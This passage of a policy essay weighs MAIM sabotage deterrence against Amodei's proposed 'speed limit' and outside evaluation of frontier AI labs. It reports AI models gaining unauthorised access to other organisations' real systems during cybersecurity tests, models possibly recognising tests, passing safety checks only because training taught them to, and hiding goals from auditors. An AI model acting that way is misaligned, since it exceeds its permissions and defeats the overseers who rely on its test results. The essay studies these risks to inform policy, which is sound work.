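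MAIM combines a prediction with a recommendation, and the researcher Oscar Delaney separates the two in his reconstruction of the argument. The prediction is that states will respond to such a bid with sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. The recommendation is that governments keep this deterrence stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside the centres. A government can accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

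*Refining MAIM* (2025) is a critique by MIRI, an institute that would rather deter advanced AI development altogether. It asks why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. The question is fair but hard for outsiders to answer, because sabotage can be secret and governments can make threats in private.

MAIM is based on the view that states have no world authority to protect them, so each tries to avoid falling behind. This is Dasdan's coordination failure with governments in place of companies. The view is probably correct but incomplete, because American AI companies would still race each other for customers and investors if the rivalry between the United States and China ended. A threat against a government restrains those companies only if the government is willing to restrain them. MIRI notes that a government may let its companies press ahead because it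 fears that interfering would hurt its own chance of winning.

For the threat of sabotage to hold a state back, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
2. They can observe the bid in time.
3. They can halt it for long enough to matter.
4. They can threaten to do so without causing a war.

**Threat to survival.** Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question whether winning the race would let a state dominate the losers completely. If it wouldn't, rivals have less to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, a threat that doesn't depend on domination. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a bid whether it succeeds or fails. But their leaders also have to believe this, and some people in power don't. In September 2026 David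 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

A state may know about a rival's project and fear it, yet still not attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

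**Observation.** A state can only respond to a bid that it recognises. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible from outside. MIRI replies that the process might be much faster, and that a line so close to the danger leaves almost no time to respond. Automation also happens gradually. If each new model takes over a little more of the research, rivals may never see a clear moment when the line is crossed. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate research, doesn't solve this, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

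Jason Ross Arnold's criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) centres on the same problem. Chips and data centres are the easiest things for a rival to count, but counting them will miss progress from better algorithms.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how hard this judgement is. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive private data, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A foreign intelligence service would have less data and no help from the company. Fully automated research may be easier to recognise than the partial speed-up METR was measuring, but a rival that waits until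 it is obvious may act too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because rivals need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and they need a believable threat to obtain the inspections. This problem goes away if both sides accept inspections for some other reason, such as fear of each other's accidents, but then the proposal depends mostly on an agreement.

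**Halting the project.** MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it, since developers can restore saved copies of a model and the computers belong to many organisations. In the policy games it describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also thinks mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

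Suppose a state gains V if its bid succeeds and loses L if it fails, and rivals will stop the project with probability q. Compared with not trying, the bid is worth (1 − q)V − qL, so the threat deters the state only if q is greater than V/(V + L). If V is 100 and L is 10, the probability that rivals stop the project must be above about 91 per cent. The calculation assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If it expects its rival to make a bid anyway, it also loses by holding back, and deterrence becomes harder.

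A delay may be enough the first time, if rivals can keep repeating it or use the time to catch up, but the target will adapt. Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors missed before 1991. An attack on an AI project could likewise succeed and leave the next project much harder to observe.

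**Avoiding war.** If rivals can't be sure of stopping a project, they can also threaten to punish the state that started it. In the example, raising that state's loss from failure from 10 to 100 lowers how certain they must be of stopping it from 91 to 50 per cent. MIRI points out that this changes the kind of deterrence. Threats to make an action fail are usually more stable than threats to punish the attempt, and punishment would mean attacking things unrelated to AI.

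Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. One large difference is that a nuclear power retaliates only after an attack, while a state under MAIM has to strike first, in peacetime, because of what it believes about another country's research. A false alarm could therefore start the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

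Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger with an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that both sides know in advance and that starts with the mildest, so the target has a chance to back down. Working through these steps takes time. A state that wants to use them all must act early, when its evidence is weak, and if it waits for good evidence it may have to skip the mild ones. Using the ladder to make the threat safer therefore requires better observation.

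### Is there a better form of deterrence?

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their defence is comparative, as the title indicates, so Caney's comparative baseline is the right test for it. A proposal that rests on a weak chain can still be the best one available, and a treaty would need observation and penalties too. If nobody can tell whether a state is automating its research, a ban on that automation is as hard to enforce as a threat against it.

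This doesn't rule out MIRI's preferred alternative, which is to deter an earlier step, such as making the most advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place. Outsiders can see factories and large data centres, so deterring an earlier step would fix the weakest part of MAIM. But it would also postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. And a state might be less willing to risk a confrontation over a data centre than over a nearly finished superintelligence, so the threat could be less believable even though the violation is easier to see.

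MAIM doesn't require leaders to be perfectly rational, but it assumes they will weigh costs and benefits when the stakes are as high as they could be. A cautious leader might give up a project that rivals would probably ruin, but one who thinks losing the race means the end of the country might accept almost any risk. MIRI thinks uncertainty could push leaders either way, and no experiment with students or gym members could settle which effect is stronger.

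The proposal does have an advantage over every parliamentary committee and treaty described so far, since nobody has to vote for it. If the prediction is right, the deterrence already exists. However, rivals would have to agree on at least some of the measures meant to make it safe. They have made a small start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

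### Amodei's speed limit

That essay, published on 30 November, is mainly about American law. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five things he wants the law to include. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

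- **Risk assessments**, whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use as well as at release.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators**, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit**, under which a company has to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
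- **Capability thresholds**, which would block the training or use of a model whose safety and security have not kept up with its abilities.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", and that capabilities need to advance more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In the November essay, he added that the size of the risk depends on choices, and the right ones can make it very small.

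Many people agree with the first part. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the second and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei thinks careful work and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. The rival view is that nobody yet knows how to make much more capable systems safe, however careful they are. A few extra months would be very useful if Amodei is right, but might achieve nothing if the rival view is correct.

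Anthropic's own experience supports Amodei on security risks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So there was security work to do once staff had time for it. But giving a superhuman system the right goals is an unfamiliar problem, unlike fixing a known type of software fault.

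### How much time would the wait gain?

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened yet but may come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that it might raise the risk of people losing control. The company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that doesn't mean its models improve eight times as fast. METR estimates, according to The Straits Times, that AI help makes them improve nearly twice as fast.

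Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. As the comparison implies, a wait would matter more as the process speeds up. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them r times as fast as the old one does, they lose w(1 − 1/r) days of progress during a wait of w days. With a 60-day wait, they lose 12 days if the new model would make them 25 per cent faster, 30 days if twice as fast, and 54 days if ten times as fast.

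By the same formula, a 60-day wait can add at most 60 days of delay per model, however fast the new model is. To add a year of delay, the wait would have to apply to at least seven models in a row.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's detailed model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A straight line through the two results suggests that even one extra year would require a wait of about six months per model, but two points give only a rough estimate, and waits that long might change how often companies train new models.

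Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be needed once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait per generation could then add at most 84 days.

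A much longer wait would conflict with another of Amodei's aims, which is to keep America's lead over China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a four-month delay would erase between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a one-year delay would erase all of it. Amodei's solution is tighter controls on chip exports to China, along with talks on safety. How long a government could accept waiting therefore depends on how well those controls work, and a critic who wants a longer wait should explain what would happen to the lead or why it doesn't matter.

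Counting the days of delay also leaves out part of the benefit, because people can use the wait to test the new model before it starts work on its successor. Sixty days could be very valuable if testers usually recognized a dangerous model within that time and somebody then stopped its use. Four of Amodei's five measures rely on outsiders or the companies themselves being able to tell that a model is dangerous.

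### Can outsiders detect the danger?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended goals, was low. The report is a good example of a written-out chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

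In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

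This is a serious problem for the plan, because limited ability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve. The reviewers could say that the models of July 2026 were probably safe, but the law is meant for significantly more capable models. On this evidence, the outsiders' judgement would be least reliable when the government most needed it.

However, the October review did not test the arrangement Amodei proposes, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, in what they describe as a fairly lightweight exercise. METR had far more access for its November reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The extra access let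 METR disagree with the company more specifically, but it did not produce the definite answer that a law blocking training above a threshold needs.

Preparing for an outside evaluation can also expose errors almost by accident. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some records. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator that had not yet started its work. The missed records contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

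Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor compares a company's statements with an accepted standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because training taught it to pass. Public scrutiny could help researchers develop better methods, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI's effect on research, saying it could help competitors move faster. A regulator would need the right to see such evidence, and other experts still couldn't check the regulator's interpretation of it.

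The evidence partly supports the assumption that outsiders can detect danger. They can find weak arguments and missing records, and more access helps them do so. Nobody has shown that they could recognise a capable model that was hiding its goals.

### Evasion, competition and capture

A company could avoid a carelessly worded speed limit in several ways. annawang (2026) works out a careful version in the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would cover a group of related models as soon as one was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

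That comparison closes a loophole. If the law compared each model with the one before it, a company could improve its models in small steps and never have to wait. Under annawang's version, the small steps add up until one triggers the rule. Limiting use to safety testing closes a second loophole. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows safety and security work of any kind, and some of that work, such as research on making a model follow instructions better, can also make the model more capable.

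A company that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, which may explain why Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days when Amodei was recommending at least 60. The Straits Times describes the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei calls the company's steps experiments and may lengthen the wait. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent early on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of their views.

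Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. That is a good question for a company that has done nothing, but if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a law that binds every company can achieve what voluntary restraint can't. Anthropic's steps show some willingness to make sacrifices, but they aren't evidence of whether its rivals would follow.

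Sacks then called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf had raised a related worry about the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had called for everyone to slow down when the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

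Amodei's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to ask how the rules would affect competitors. They would exempt small companies, which a frontier company would not want if it aimed to burden them. But a company approaching the frontier would have to pay for evaluators and testing just as it became a serious rival, and the largest companies could afford this most easily. The wait would slow the leader and help others catch up if it applied only to models better than everyone else's, but it would slow everyone and protect the leader if it applied whenever a company improved on its own last model.

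Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than the new national law in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them. Companies that want protection from regulation often ask for the opposite, a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. However, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in October, which would have overridden so much state law that he thought it not clearly better than passing nothing. The charge of capture therefore can't be settled from the essay, because it depends on the bill that Congress eventually considers, and particularly on who chooses and pays the evaluators.

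Such a bill is doubtful for now. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reports an appetite there for strict AI regulation. But President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Outside evaluation has better prospects than the rest, since the White House Accord already includes a voluntary form of it. A speed limit would probably require a change of president or a serious enough accident.

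### What could be learned before adoption

Some of these disagreements are about facts that governments and companies could find out fairly cheaply before anyone adopted either proposal.

Researchers can test whether evaluators detect hidden goals by training a model to have one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, did not. This result is encouraging for embedded evaluators, but the model was far weaker than today's, and four teams is a very small sample. A government could repeat the test with current models and the evaluators it planned to license. If the evaluators missed most of the hidden goals, the government would have no good reason to rely on them to block dangerous training.

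How much time a wait gains depends largely on how much faster research goes with each new model than with the one before. A company could measure this by randomly giving some of its researchers the new model and others the old one, and comparing what they achieve. If the difference were small, a 60-day wait would gain very little for now, and its supporters would have to defend it mainly as time for testing.

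A state could also test whether it would recognise a rival's bid for superintelligence. It could give its analysts only the kind of information they would have about a foreign company, ask them to estimate how far several domestic companies had automated their research, and compare the estimates with the companies' private records. Frequent mistakes would be strong evidence against MAIM. Accurate estimates would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a foreign company would be trying to hide its progress.

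Other disagreements would remain. No test or policy game can show beforehand whether a frightened government would back down or go to war. Nobody can know how much safety research an extra four months would produce, because that depends on discoveries not yet made. The largest benefits of each proposal depend on the answers to these questions. The ratings in the table are judgements as of early December 2026, and new tests or events could change several of them.

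| Criterion | MAIM | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | **Undetermined.** States do compete, but companies also drive the race | **Strong** on commercial pressure; **undetermined** on whether more time would make AI safe |
| Mechanism | **Weak.** Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it | **Strong** on the direction of the effect; **weak** on its size, about four months in one model |
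| Detection | **Weak.** Rivals may not recognise gradual automation in time | **Undetermined.** Outsiders find some faults, but may miss hidden goals |
| Behaviour | **Undetermined.** Extreme stakes could make leaders cautious or reckless | **Undetermined.** Careful wording can close some loopholes, but companies will look for others |
| Adoption | **Strong** if the deterrence already exists; **weak** for measures that rivals must agree on | **Weak** for the speed limit under the present administration; better for outside evaluation |
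| Enforcement | **Weak.** Carrying out the threat could start a war | **Undetermined.** It depends on the regulator's staff, powers and access to evidence |
| Durability | **Undetermined.** Projects may become easier to hide | **Undetermined.** Rivalry with China and later governments could weaken the law |
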